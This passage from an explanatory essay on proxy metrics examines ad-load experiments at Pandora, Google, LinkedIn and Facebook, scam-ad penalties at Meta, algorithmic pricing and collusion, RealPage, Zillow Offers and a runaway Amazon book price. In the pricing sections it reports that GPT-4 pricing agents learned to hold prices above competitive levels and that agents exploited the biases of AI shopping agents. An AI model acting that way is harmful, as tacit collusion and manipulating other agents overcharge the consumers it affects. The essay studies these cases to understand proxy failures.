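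The auction between ads A and B shows how such a penalty can work, though Meta's actual formula may differ. If A is a suspected scam and the system cuts its score by 40%, from 3.0 cents to 1.8, B wins. But A can win again by bidding more than $2.67, and would then pay about $2.67 per click instead of $1.60. The penalty removes scams that cannot afford the higher price, and the platform earns more from each scam that pays it. Stone said Meta's tests found fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue after the change. These tests are useful because they measured both the proxy and part of the users' goal, but Meta gave no figures and described only one strength of penalty.

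Advertisers also adapted to the rules. Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, and its staff found that 77% violated the spirit of Meta's policies but not the letter. In China, where Meta sells most ads through agencies, consultants hired by Meta described specialists who exploited weaknesses in its enforcement. Ads bought through top agencies stayed up while they waited for a second review, and according to one document, the delay gave scammers enough time to reach large audiences.

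Meta tightened and then relaxed its enforcement against these advertisers in China. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut banned ads' share of Chinese ad revenue from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team and ended a freeze on new agencies, and by mid-2025 the share had returned to 16%. According to a document, the team had been asked to pause its work after "follow-up from Zuck". Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure but had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams worldwide. There was no control group, so changes in the advertisers themselves could account for part of the fall and rise.

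These figures describe the strength of enforcement, not how hard the auction optimized for clicks or revenue. Meta's staff had estimated the harm, so the company was not simply misled by its proxy. One document barred the team vetting advertisers from taking actions that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue, though Stone said this was not a hard limit. The proxy failed users by treating clicks on scams as a sign of interest. But Meta's decision to tolerate much of the resulting revenue reflected a conflict between its goals and its users' goals, which more accurate click predictions would not resolve.

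## Ad load and delayed losses of users

A service's ad load is the number of ads it shows per hour, page or session. Raising the ad load brings in more money immediately, but people may tire of the ads and gradually use the service less. The number of ads played this month is therefore only a proxy for the company's goal, profit over several years. Users have a different goal, which is a service worth their time.

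### Pandora's nine ad loads

The best published dose-response evidence from a deployed service comes from Pandora, an American internet radio company. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on almost 35 million listeners that ran for 21 months, from June 2014 to April 2016.

Pandora's free service plays audio ads between songs. When the experiment began, the service had four ad breaks per hour, which alternated between one ad and two. The company randomly assigned about 1.8 million listeners to each of nine groups, one for each combination of three, four or six breaks per hour and an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. Another 18 million listeners stayed on the usual schedule as a control group. Listeners kept their group's schedule throughout the experiment, and new listeners were randomly assigned to groups as they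 signed up.

People heard fewer ads than these schedules imply. Pandora varied the load only in its mobile app, which accounted for about 80% of listening, and it could play an ad only when a song ended. It also ran out of suitable ads, because advertisers choose their audiences and limit how often one person hears the same ad. The scheduled loads ranged from 3 to 12 ads per hour, but the average number heard ranged from 2.7 to 5.0, with the highest average 84% above the lowest. The table shows the ads each group heard per hour and its listening time in the final month as a percentage of the control group's.

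| | 1 ad per break | 1.5 ads per break | 2 ads per break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 breaks per hour | 2.7 ads, 101.8% | 3.2 ads, 100.7% | 3.7 ads, 99.8% |
| 4 breaks per hour | 3.1 ads, 101.1% | 3.6 ads, 99.8% | 4.3 ads, 98.2% |
| 6 breaks per hour | 3.6 ads, 99.9% | 4.3 ads, 98.6% | 5.0 ads, 97.1% |

The results lie very close to a straight line. If a is the number of ads heard per hour,

listening time = 107.6 − 2.082a

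Each extra ad per hour cut listening by 2.08% of the control group's level, with a margin of error of about 0.23 points. Goli and colleagues also tested a quadratic and a logarithmic term, and neither was statistically significant. Three breaks of two ads and six breaks of one ad gave similar loads and almost the same listening time, though there was weak evidence that people preferred shorter, more frequent breaks.

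About 40% of the lost listening came from people who did not listen at all in the final month, 42% from people who still listened but on fewer days, and only 18% from less listening per day. More ads also led some people to buy Pandora's ad-free subscription, which cost $4.99 a month. Each extra ad per hour raised the share of listeners with a subscription by 0.14 percentage points, but raised the share who had stopped listening by 0.34 points.

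The experiment showed no overoptimization in total ads heard. The group with the highest ad load heard 38% more ads per hour than the control group and listened 2.9% less, so it heard about 34% more ads in total. But if listening time is any guide to what listeners got from the service, each increase in ad load, starting from the lowest level tested, made the service worse for them.

Pandora could not have learned this from its ordinary records. Goli and colleagues applied several standard statistical methods to the control group alone, where ad load varied with age, city and listening habits. They estimated that each extra ad reduced listening time by between 3.5% and 11.5%. These estimates were too high partly because people who listen for many hours use up the ads aimed at them and then hear fewer per hour. In the records, more ads also appeared to reduce subscriptions, when in fact they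 increase them.

### Stretching the line

The total number of ads heard is the ad load multiplied by listening time, or a(107.6 − 2.082a). It peaks at a = 25.8, where its slope, 107.6 − 4.164a, is zero. If the line held, Pandora could increase the total by raising the ad load to about 26 ads per hour, five times the highest load it tested. Listening would then be 46% below the control group's level.

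No measurements support extending the line that far. If each extra ad per hour instead removes 2.08% of the remaining listening, the prediction for the highest tested load changes by less than 0.1 percentage points, but the peak moves from 26 ads per hour to 48. If every 1% increase in ad load instead removes a fixed 0.075% of listening, that prediction changes by about half a percentage point, and the total never peaks.

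The group with the highest ad load had slots for 8.1 ads per hour but heard 5.0, because Pandora had no suitable ads for the rest. To fill 26 slots, it would probably have had to charge advertisers less, and revenue would then peak before the number of ads did. The listening figures also include hours from paying subscribers, who hear no ads. Since a higher load produces more subscribers, ad-supported listening falls faster than the line indicates.

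Outsiders cannot work out the most profitable ad load. The researchers' agreement with Pandora did not allow them to publish a full cost-benefit analysis, which would have required the company's advertising revenue figures.

### Why short tests miss the loss

In the first month or two of Pandora's experiment, a 1% increase in ad load reduced listening by about 0.02%, but by the end the reduction was 0.07%. The effect grew for a year and levelled off after 12 to 15 months, as people learned how many ads to expect and changed their habits. Goli and colleagues conclude that a test lasting a month or two could have understated the loss by a factor of three. Extrapolating a line only a third as steep would put the peak in total ads at about 74 per hour, so using the short test would have made an already bad extrapolation much worse.

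*Novelty and Primacy* (2021), a paper on long-term effects in online experiments, points out that product owners often have to trade a gain in one metric against a loss in another, and can choose wrongly if the lasting effect differs from the one they observed. With ad load, early results are biased in favor of more ads, because the extra ads play from the first day while most of the loss of users comes later. How much this matters depends on the size of the loss. At Pandora, going from 3.6 to 4.6 ads per hour would raise the total number of ads heard by about 27% at first and 25% in the long run, so a manager who looked only at that total would have made the same decision either way.

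Google found another kind of delayed loss in its search ads. People who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads, and people who see good ones learn to click more. Google calls these effects ads blindness and ads sightedness. Running an A/B test for longer does not measure this learning well, because the immediate effect of a change also drifts with the seasons and with other updates to the system, and this drift can be larger than the learned effect.

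Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang's *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* describes two designs that Google used to separate the immediate effect of a change in ads from its lasting effect on users' behavior. The first adds to an ordinary test a "post-period", when both groups see the same ads after several months of different treatment. Any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what they experienced before. The drawback is that the lasting effect can be measured only after the test is over.

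The second, the cookie-day design, lets Google measure users' learning every day. Google identifies returning browsers by cookies, small files stored on the user's device. One group of cookies gets the new treatment for the whole test. Each day Google also gives the treatment to a fresh random selection from a large pool that otherwise sees the usual ads. Both groups see the same ads that day, but only the permanent group has had weeks or months to learn from them. The difference in their click rates measures the learning so far.

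Google plotted this difference for ten changes to its ad load and ranking. In each case people's willingness to click moved towards a new equilibrium, quickly at first and then more slowly. The curves were roughly exponential:

learned change after time t = L(1 − e^(−rt))

L is the eventual change and r is the learning rate, which was about the same for all ten. The invented example below shows how such a curve can hide a loss. Extra ads raise clicks by 10% on the first day, but users' willingness to click eventually falls by 12%, and half of that fall happens in the first 60 days.

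| Days since the change | 0 | 14 | 60 | 120 | 365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to click | 0% | −1.8% | −6.0% | −9.0% | −11.8% |
| Total clicks | +10.0% | +8.0% | +3.4% | +0.1% | −3.0% |

A two-week test would show an 8% gain from a change that eventually causes a 3% loss. A longer test helps, but the gain takes four months to disappear.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the research paper behind these designs, attributes the learning to the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, meaning how relevant each ad was and how good the page it led to was. Google used this finding to build a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements, which gave it a better proxy for everyday tests. The model had very little training data because each data point took a study of about three months. It could predict the effects of many changes to the ads system, but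 the researchers found changes to the page's design much harder to understand.

The studies led Google to change the ranking function in its search auction in 2011 to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad, with more weight on whether users were satisfied after clicking. They also led Google to cut the ad load on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

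If so, Google had been showing more ads on phones than was in its own interest, which is overoptimization in the full sense. This is the clearest example in the research on ad load, but Google has not published the revenue at each load, so outsiders cannot tell where the peak was or how far past it the company had gone. Phones and the way people used them also changed over those two years, although Google's randomized experiments should have separated the effect of the ads from such trends.

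The delayed part of the loss can be smaller than the immediate part. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) used a version of Google's cookie-day design on LinkedIn. They set the minimum gap between ads at values from 3 to 9 (the normal setting was 6), with about a million members at each fixed setting. More ads raised revenue but lowered both the click rate on ads and interactions with the feed. Over about three months, the additional effect of learning was much smaller than the immediate effect, whereas at Pandora it was about twice as large as the immediate effect.

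Most of the long-term effects at LinkedIn were still growing when Yan and colleagues reported them after three months, and Pandora's listeners took a year or more to adjust. LinkedIn members who rarely visited were slow to react, while those who came every day settled quickly. Because daily visitors produce most of the activity, the total number of interactions showed no measurable long-term effect, but the number of people interacting did change over time. A company that watches only total activity could overlook the gradual loss of its occasional users.

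### Facebook without most of its ads

An experiment on Facebook found that users responded weakly to a much larger change in ad load. For *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 US users in 2024 and had them install a browser extension. After six weeks of observation, the extension began hiding nearly all ads from one group. About one in eight items they saw had been an ad, and the extension cut that share by 82% relative to a control group. Over the next six weeks, their active time on Facebook rose by only 6%, or 39 seconds a day.

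That increase was not statistically distinguishable from zero in the main analysis, but it was significant in two other analyses that limited the influence of unusually heavy users. In the main analysis, a 1% change in ad load changed the time people spent by about 0.07% in the opposite direction, which matches Pandora's long-run figure. Extending Pandora's line to zero ads gives a prediction of 7.6% more listening than in the control group.

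The effect of ads tripled over a year at Pandora but showed no growth over 19 weeks at Facebook. However, the Facebook experiment compared groups of only about 400 people each, too few to reveal a gradual change of a few percent. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants could still see ads on their phones. And because the researchers recruited through Facebook ads, they probably missed many of the people who dislike ads most.

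A second part of the experiment did show a delayed loss. For another group, the extension kept the number of ads the same but replaced many of them with ads that Facebook had chosen for other people. This had no significant effect on the time these users spent on Facebook in the first six weeks, but their active time fell by 13% over 19 weeks. This fits Google's conclusion that people learn from the quality of the ads they see, and suggests that a few irrelevant ads can do more harm than many relevant ones.

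Facebook has run a much longer experiment, keeping ads out of the main feed of a random 0.5% of its users since 2013. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people who did not, which means that removing ads raised time by about 10%. Scaling up the browser experiment to a complete removal of ads gives an increase of about 7%. The long-run effect may be somewhat larger than the short-run effect, but there is no sign of a threefold difference. A Stanford HAI article about the nine-year experiment reported no difference in time, which conflicts with the paper's figure.

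Brynjolfsson and colleagues also measured how much users valued the service. In 2022 they offered 53,083 people in 13 countries a randomly chosen amount between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month. A random sample of those who accepted later received the offer for real, so people had a reason to answer honestly. The median price for giving up Facebook was $31.95 among people without ads and $31.04 among people with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. There was also no sign that ads had driven people off the platform, since those who saw ads had been members for slightly longer.

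Time on the platform is thus a doubtful measure of the users' goal, since ads reduced it without detectably reducing what Facebook was worth to people. But the margin of error is wide enough that an ad-free Facebook could be worth about $3 more a month to them, and the company's worldwide revenue at the time was $3.18 per user per month. Ads could be costing users nearly as much as they earn for Facebook, and this survey might not have detected it. Five of the seven authors worked for Meta during the research. The experiment also compares only ads with no ads, so it cannot show how the cost to users changes with the ad load.

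### Ad load as a measure of optimization

Ad load is only a loose measure of optimization strength, because managers can set it at any level for any reason. Pandora chose nine loads and assigned them to listeners at random, so the highest load did not result from more optimization than the others. The experiment therefore measured how listeners respond to ads rather than what happens when an optimizer gets stronger.

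A system optimized only for the number of ads played this month would keep raising the ad load, and a more powerful version would raise it faster. Google, by contrast, put more effort into finding what served it in the long run, and as a result halved the number of ads it showed on phones.

Optimization can also become stronger while the average ad load stays the same. In *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) analysed a later Pandora experiment that varied the ad load of more than seven million users over 18 months. They trained a machine-learning model to predict how each person would respond, then used it to redistribute ads among listeners. An earlier version of the paper, *Personalized Versioning* (2023), explains that the best allocation is hard to guess because listeners with higher incomes are more likely to pay for a subscription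 to avoid ads, but also tend to value their time more, so extra ads might drive them away altogether.

With the total number of ads unchanged, the new allocation raised subscription profits by an estimated 7% and did not reduce advertising profits. Pandora would have had to raise the ad load by more than 22% to get as many subscribers while giving every listener the same load. Consumer welfare fell by an estimated 2%. Someone who tracked only the average ad load would have seen no change, even though the company had gained at its listeners' expense. These figures are estimates from listeners whose randomly assigned load happened to match the one the model would have chosen, not results of a launch.

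Facebook's ad loads vary from person to person. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that lasting differences between users accounted for 67% of the daily variation. The average load was about 13%, and users their model predicted to be more sensitive to ads had loads nearly two percentage points lower. Their theory predicts this pattern for a company that maximizes profit, since it earns more by showing more ads to people who will tolerate them. A service's average load is therefore weak evidence of how heavily it has optimized the load for any one user.

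Personalization makes the problem of delay worse in one respect. Goli, Reiley and Zhang found that the effect of ad load on subscriptions settled within six months, while its effect on listening took more than a year. A company that judged its new ad allocation after six months would see nearly all of the extra subscriptions but miss much of the change in how long people listen.

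## Pricing algorithms

Pricing software automatically sets a seller's prices using data on rivals' prices, demand and costs, usually to increase profit. When it works, it improves the proxy and serves the owner's goal, and any loss falls on buyers. Economists normally expect competition to protect buyers, because a seller who overcharges loses customers to a cheaper rival. If the software weakens that competition, buyers pay more and the owner has no reason to object.

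Pricing software can also fail its owner, for instance by offering too much for houses or listing a book at a price nobody would pay. The owner has a strong incentive to correct such errors, but correcting them would not help buyers when the software benefits its owner by keeping prices high.

### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

Sellers can keep prices above the competitive level by explicit agreement, which antitrust law forbids. They can also do it tacitly, if each expects rivals to respond to a price cut with cuts of their own. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) notes that tacit coordination without communication is generally lawful under US law.

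Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs could learn to collude by trial and error. Their main simulation has two sellers of similar products, each with a cost of 1 per unit. If each seller sets its best price given the other's, both charge about 1.47. Their joint profit is highest when both charge about 1.92, the price a monopolist would set.

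Each seller uses Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with an estimated long-run value for every price it could charge in every situation, where the situation is the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations and 3,375 cells. In each period the program does three things:

1. It picks the price with the highest value in the current situation or, with some probability, a random price. This probability starts at 100% and gradually falls towards zero.
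2. It observes its profit.
3. It updates the cell it has just used:

new value = (1 − α) · old value + α · (profit + δ · best value in the next situation)

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the weight on future profits, set at 0.95. The programs exchange no messages, are not instructed to cooperate and start with no information about the market. A session ends when neither program's preferred prices have changed for 100,000 periods.

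Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain, which is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly:

profit gain = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and how quickly exploration declined, the average gain ranged from 70% to 90%. It was 85% at the setting they examined most closely, where the most common shared price was 1.78. Their demand formula also implies how much buyers lose. In the table, buyers' surplus is the difference between what purchases are worth to buyers and what they pay.

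| | Competition | Common learned price | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.47 | 1.78 | 1.92 |
| Profit of both sellers together | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Buyers' surplus | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

Buyers lose more than a third of their surplus at the learned price. About a quarter of what they lose does not go to the sellers, because some people stop buying.

To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period and then let it resume its own strategy. When the starting price was 1.78, the other program responded with a cut of about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. A cut to 1.58 raises the first program's profit by about 10% while its rival still charges 1.78, but the rival's response turned this gain into an average loss of 3% in discounted profit. More than 95% of such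 cuts were unprofitable. After a small forced cut, both prices fell further before recovering, which would be odd if they were simply drifting back to their resting point.

Economists call this response punishment, and many of them regard it as what distinguishes collusion from prices that are merely high. Two further tests are consistent with collusion. In one, programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish, priced almost competitively. In the other, lowering the weight on future profits to 0.35 reduced the profit gain to 16%, and up to 12 of those 16 percentage points could come from the spacing of the available prices.

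The clearest dose-response relationship in these simulations is between the number of sellers and the profit gain, which was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. This shows the effect of more competition, but gives little evidence about what happens as each seller's software improves.

The programs also learned slowly. At a mid-range setting, they took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if each period lasts five minutes, though prices began to rise long before that. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% before recovering, so a company could not train its software in private and start colluding on the first day.

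### Would better learning lower prices?

A Q-learning program updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged. Suppose it tries a price cut early on, while its rival is still choosing prices at random, and earns little. It records a low value for that cut and, as it explores less, may never try it again, even if the cut would now be profitable. Prices would then be high because the programs had failed to learn that cutting them was profitable. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023, based on simulations, that seemingly collusive outcomes can come from imperfect exploration of this kind and need not involve sophisticated algorithms.

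If they are right, stronger optimization would help buyers, and some later results support them. *Learning to Charge More* summarizes research from 2022 in which programs that learned only from the prices they charged could keep prices close to monopoly levels. Programs priced competitively when they also calculated what other prices would have earned and learned from that. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) describes another analysis in which Q-learning with enough random exploration showed no collusion. Better forecasts can also undermine a cartel. Fisher (2025), a lawyer, cites models in which a firm that foresees high demand has more to gain by undercutting the others.

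The simulations by Calvano and colleagues partly contradict this. Profit gains tended to be largest with extensive exploration, although too much reduced them. With three sellers, the gain rose from 64% to nearly 75% when the programs explored more, to suit their larger tables, and had a lower learning rate. At the main setting, each program's strategy was the best response to the other's in about half of the sessions. The average program could have gained only 0.2% by switching to its best response, less than if it had been making a gross mistake.

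In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) replicated the experiment and then tested the learned strategies with learning switched off. They reproduced the high prices and the response to a forced cut. But they concluded that the response deters only a kind of cut that no optimizer would choose, and that prices stay high because the programs never try profitable cuts. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.2% figure. One possible difference is the definition of cheating, since the forced program returned to its old strategy after one period, while a seller that cheats on purpose need not.

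Even without punishment, high prices can result from sellers optimizing rather than making mistakes. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) studies a seller that commits to a "no-regret" algorithm, one that in the long run earns nearly as much as the best single price would have earned against the same rival prices. A second seller then chooses its own pricing, taking this algorithm into account. Prices end up close to monopoly levels even if the second seller never reacts to the first and so cannot be making threats.

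A more flexible learner doesn't reliably restore competition either. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) replaced the table of values with neural networks, and those programs also learned high prices, with a recognizable pattern of reward and punishment. The effect of stronger learning therefore seems to depend on what improves. Knowing what untried prices would have earned pushes prices down, while predicting rivals' responses better can push them up. The cause of high prices matters to a regulator, even though buyers pay the same in either case. *Learning to Charge More* proves that high prices can last without any punishment, so a test that looks for punishment would miss them.

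### Pricing by language models

Language models remove the delay that made the older programs seem impractical. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first circulated in 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a market much like the one Calvano and colleagues had used. In each period, an agent read a record of past prices, sales and profits, wrote notes for later periods and set a price. The agents reached prices above the competitive level within 300 periods, whereas Q-learning took hundreds of thousands. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) adds that competitors may be able to exploit the older programs, another reason firms might prefer language models.

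Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the agents' instructions. Both told the agent to pursue long-run profit, but one added a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were higher without the reminder, although they exceeded the competitive level under both versions. The agents' written notes suggest that worry about starting a price war was part of the reason. The experiment compared only two wordings, and it does not show whether a more capable model would charge more.

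Later work has studied markets more complex than two identical sellers of one product. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which language-model firms that sold several goods divided the market by specializing in different goods, without communicating. It also describes a 2026 finding that a shopping platform and its sellers can independently learn complementary strategies that harm consumers by exploiting the biases of the AI agents that shop for them.

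*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies pit identical or nearly identical agents against each other, while real firms use different models, instructions and data. Calvano and colleagues had raised a similar doubt about their own programs, which may have coordinated more easily because they were of the same type. The laboratory results are therefore more relevant to markets where many sellers buy the same software.

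### Evidence from shops, petrol stations and landlords

Software can raise prices just by changing them faster. For a 2023 paper, Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay collected hourly prices for allergy medicines at five large US online retailers. Some retailers could change prices every hour, one changed them daily, and others changed them weekly. The daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest ones for the same products, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

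Their explanation requires neither learning nor collusion. A slow retailer knows that a faster one will undercut whatever price it sets, so it gains little by setting a low one. For example, if one seller in the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues had to fix its price for a week and the other then responded with its most profitable price, the slow seller would do best by charging about 1.64, and the fast one would then charge about 1.55. Both prices are above the competitive price of 1.47, and both sellers would earn more than if they set prices at the same time. Brown and MacKay estimated that such differences in technology raised average prices by about 5% in the market they studied.

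The frequency of price changes has three levels, so it can be treated like a dose. But it was not randomly assigned, and a retailer with slow technology may also have more loyal customers, who would accept higher prices anyway. The retailers with the fastest software had the lowest prices, so better software does not simply lead to higher prices. In the model, the harm comes from the difference in speed between retailers.

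#### German petrol stations

The best field evidence on adoption comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report their prices and AI pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how its prices reacted to crude oil costs and local weather. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, explain in a 2023 article of the same name that the team counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed most sharply within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

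A station may adopt software because its business is already changing, which would make it hard to tell cause from effect. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that headquarters often help pay for new technology. Adoption raised margins by about 15% on average. A brand that introduces software might change other things at the same time, so this method only reduces the problem.

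The comparison between kinds of market is more telling. If the software only forecast demand better, it should help a station with no local competitors as well. Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only at stations that had competitors. In an earlier working paper, Assad and colleagues reported the results for places with exactly two stations:

| Stations using the software | None | One of two | Both |
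|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the market's margins | baseline | no change | +28% |

Clark and Ershov report that in markets with two or three petrol stations, margins rose by almost 40% where every station adopted a pricing algorithm, compared with markets where none did. Researchers have found increases of about the same size when petrol stations coordinate. Stations in the markets where all had adopted also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut at once, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station gains no customers by cutting its price if its rivals match every cut immediately.

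In this study, the software had no effect until every station in a local market had adopted it. Anyone who had tested it at one station and watched the local market would have concluded that it was harmless to drivers. The theory of unequal speeds does not explain this pattern well, because under that theory a single fast seller should be enough to raise prices. An explanation that requires software on both sides, such as learned coordination, fits the petrol data better. The evidence is still indirect, and Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by the companies involved.

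#### Rental software

In US rental housing, many landlords used the same pricing software and supplied it with private data. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim studied apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019 and found that rents rose more in booms and fell more in downturns in buildings with pricing software than in other buildings in the same market. According to Fisher, the software's defenders cite this responsiveness because it can mean cheaper rents in a recession. But rents were higher where more landlords had adopted the software, even in buildings without it. In a later version of the paper, Calder-Wang and Kim found evidence that adopters priced as if they were maximizing joint profit, and estimated the cost at about $25 a month per apartment.

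Exposure was the share of a local market that used the software. Landlords chose when to adopt it and may have done so in cities where they expected rents to rise, so the relationship between adoption and rents is less certain than one from an experiment.

RealPage, the best-known supplier, gives landlords daily rent recommendations. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and several states sued the company, alleging that it used landlords' confidential data to help them avoid competing. Attorneys general also alleged that RealPage pressed landlords to accept its recommendations automatically. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used the software to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to the Charlotte broadcaster WSOC-TV.

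The federal part of the case ended in a settlement announced in November 2025. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). A judge approved the deal in May 2026, according to Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* lists the proposed terms. RealPage may not use competitors' private data to calculate rents, and any private data it uses to train its models must be at least 12 months old. Its models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state, and it must remove or redesign features that limited price decreases.

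Renters brought a separate class action against RealPage and about 50 large landlords. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements in October 2026. The settlements cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The defendants deny wrongdoing, and the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, states that the court had not decided who was right.

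One major case, brought by nine states, continues. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) reports that around the start of October 2026 a court refused to dismiss it. None of these outcomes establishes how much the software raised rents. They also do not settle what the law should do about programs that learn by themselves to keep prices high, because the allegations concern shared confidential data, while the German petrol stations needed only public prices.

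### Zillow and the offers that were too high

Zillow, a US property website, began buying houses directly from owners in 2018, planning to repair and resell them. It based its offers on software that estimated what each house would sell for. In November 2021 the company announced that it would close this business, Zillow Offers, and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million for the third quarter, and its home-buying segment lost $881 million over the year. The estimated resale price was a proxy for the actual resale price, and Zillow, which owned the software, bore the loss.

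A buyer whose price estimates are right on average can still lose money, because homeowners decide which offers to accept. An owner who knows the basement is damp will accept an offer that ignores the problem, while an owner whose house is better than it looks will decline. This resembles the winner's curse in ad auctions, except that here the seller makes the selection.

Suppose Zillow aims to pay $20,000 less than each house is worth, and its estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $20,000. Suppose also that owners know the true value and accept any offer no more than $10,000 below it. The table shows the results for these invented figures and for two variations.

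| | Original policy | All offers $10,000 higher | Original policy, errors half as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers accepted | 31% | 50% | 16% |
| Average price paid, relative to true value | $2,800 above | $6,000 above | $4,800 below |

Under the original policy, the company plans a margin of $20,000 per house but loses $2,800, before repairs and other costs. If it raises its offers, it buys more houses and loses more on each. With more accurate estimates, it makes a profit but buys fewer houses, which is a problem if it has promised investors rapid growth.

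This kind of selection probably contributed to Zillow's losses, but there are other explanations. Zillow itself emphasized the difficulty of forecasting prices several months ahead. House prices had risen unusually fast in early 2021 and then slowed, so a model that had adjusted to the boom would have overestimated resale prices even if owners had accepted offers at random. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that managers had also deliberately raised offers to meet targets for the number of houses bought. If so, a different proxy, purchase volume, caused much of the loss. Shortages of workers and materials also delayed repairs, so Zillow was left with unsold houses while the market cooled.

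A rival, Opendoor, kept buying homes through that autumn, which suggests that Zillow's own decisions mattered. But Opendoor lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when higher mortgage rates weakened the market, so the business was risky even for a company that had avoided Zillow's mistakes.

The number of houses Zillow bought might serve as a measure of how strongly it optimized the proxy. It bought 3,805 houses in the second quarter of 2021 and 9,680 in the third, when it also took the large write-down. However, the market slowed and Zillow raised its offers over the same months, so data from two quarters cannot separate the effects of these changes. The most useful evidence would be Zillow's estimation errors for accepted and rejected offers, grouped by how generous the offers were. If the main problem was that owners chose which offers to accept, the estimates would have been much too high for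 the accepted offers and too low for the rejected ones.

### A $23 million book about flies

In April 2011, two sellers on Amazon were each asking more than $1 million for new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. Used copies started at $35.54. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how the biologist Michael Eisen noticed the prices and worked out the cause. Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price at 0.9983 times the price of the other, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook changed its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

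Each rule makes some sense on its own. Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest by a small amount. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy, and planned to buy profnath's if an order came in, so it needed to charge more than profnath did. But together the rules multiply bordeebook's price in every round by

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684

which is an increase of nearly 27%. After n rounds, the price is its starting value times 1.2684ⁿ. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives bordeebook's price when Eisen first looked as $2,198,177.95.

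| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bordeebook's price, in millions | $2.20 | $2.79 | $3.54 | $7.22 | $23.70 |

The formula reaches the final price in exactly ten rounds, which matches the dates in January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011). The article reports that Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. If the spiral had begun at $134.97, it would have needed 38 rounds to pass $1 million and 51 to pass $23.7 million. At one round a day, the sellers would have overlooked it for seven weeks.

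This case shows unusually clearly how the price depended on the number of repricing rounds, because the rule is known and the price was recorded after many different numbers of rounds. The number of rounds doesn't measure optimization strength, though, because neither program searched for a better price or used information about sales. The failure is closest to Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal kind, since basing a price on a competitor's is reasonable only while the competitor's price is reasonable. Faster software would have produced the same prices sooner. At one round an hour, the price would have passed $23 million in about two days. A limit on the price would have prevented the failure, and so would a larger discount. If bordeebook's rule had stayed the same, profnath would have had to undercut it by at least 21.3%, instead of 0.17%, to stop the rise.

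Once the book's price was far above what any buyer would pay, raising it by millions more in each round did not increase the sellers' loss. They could lose at most the profit on the copies they might have sold.

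## Language models trained on approval and test scores

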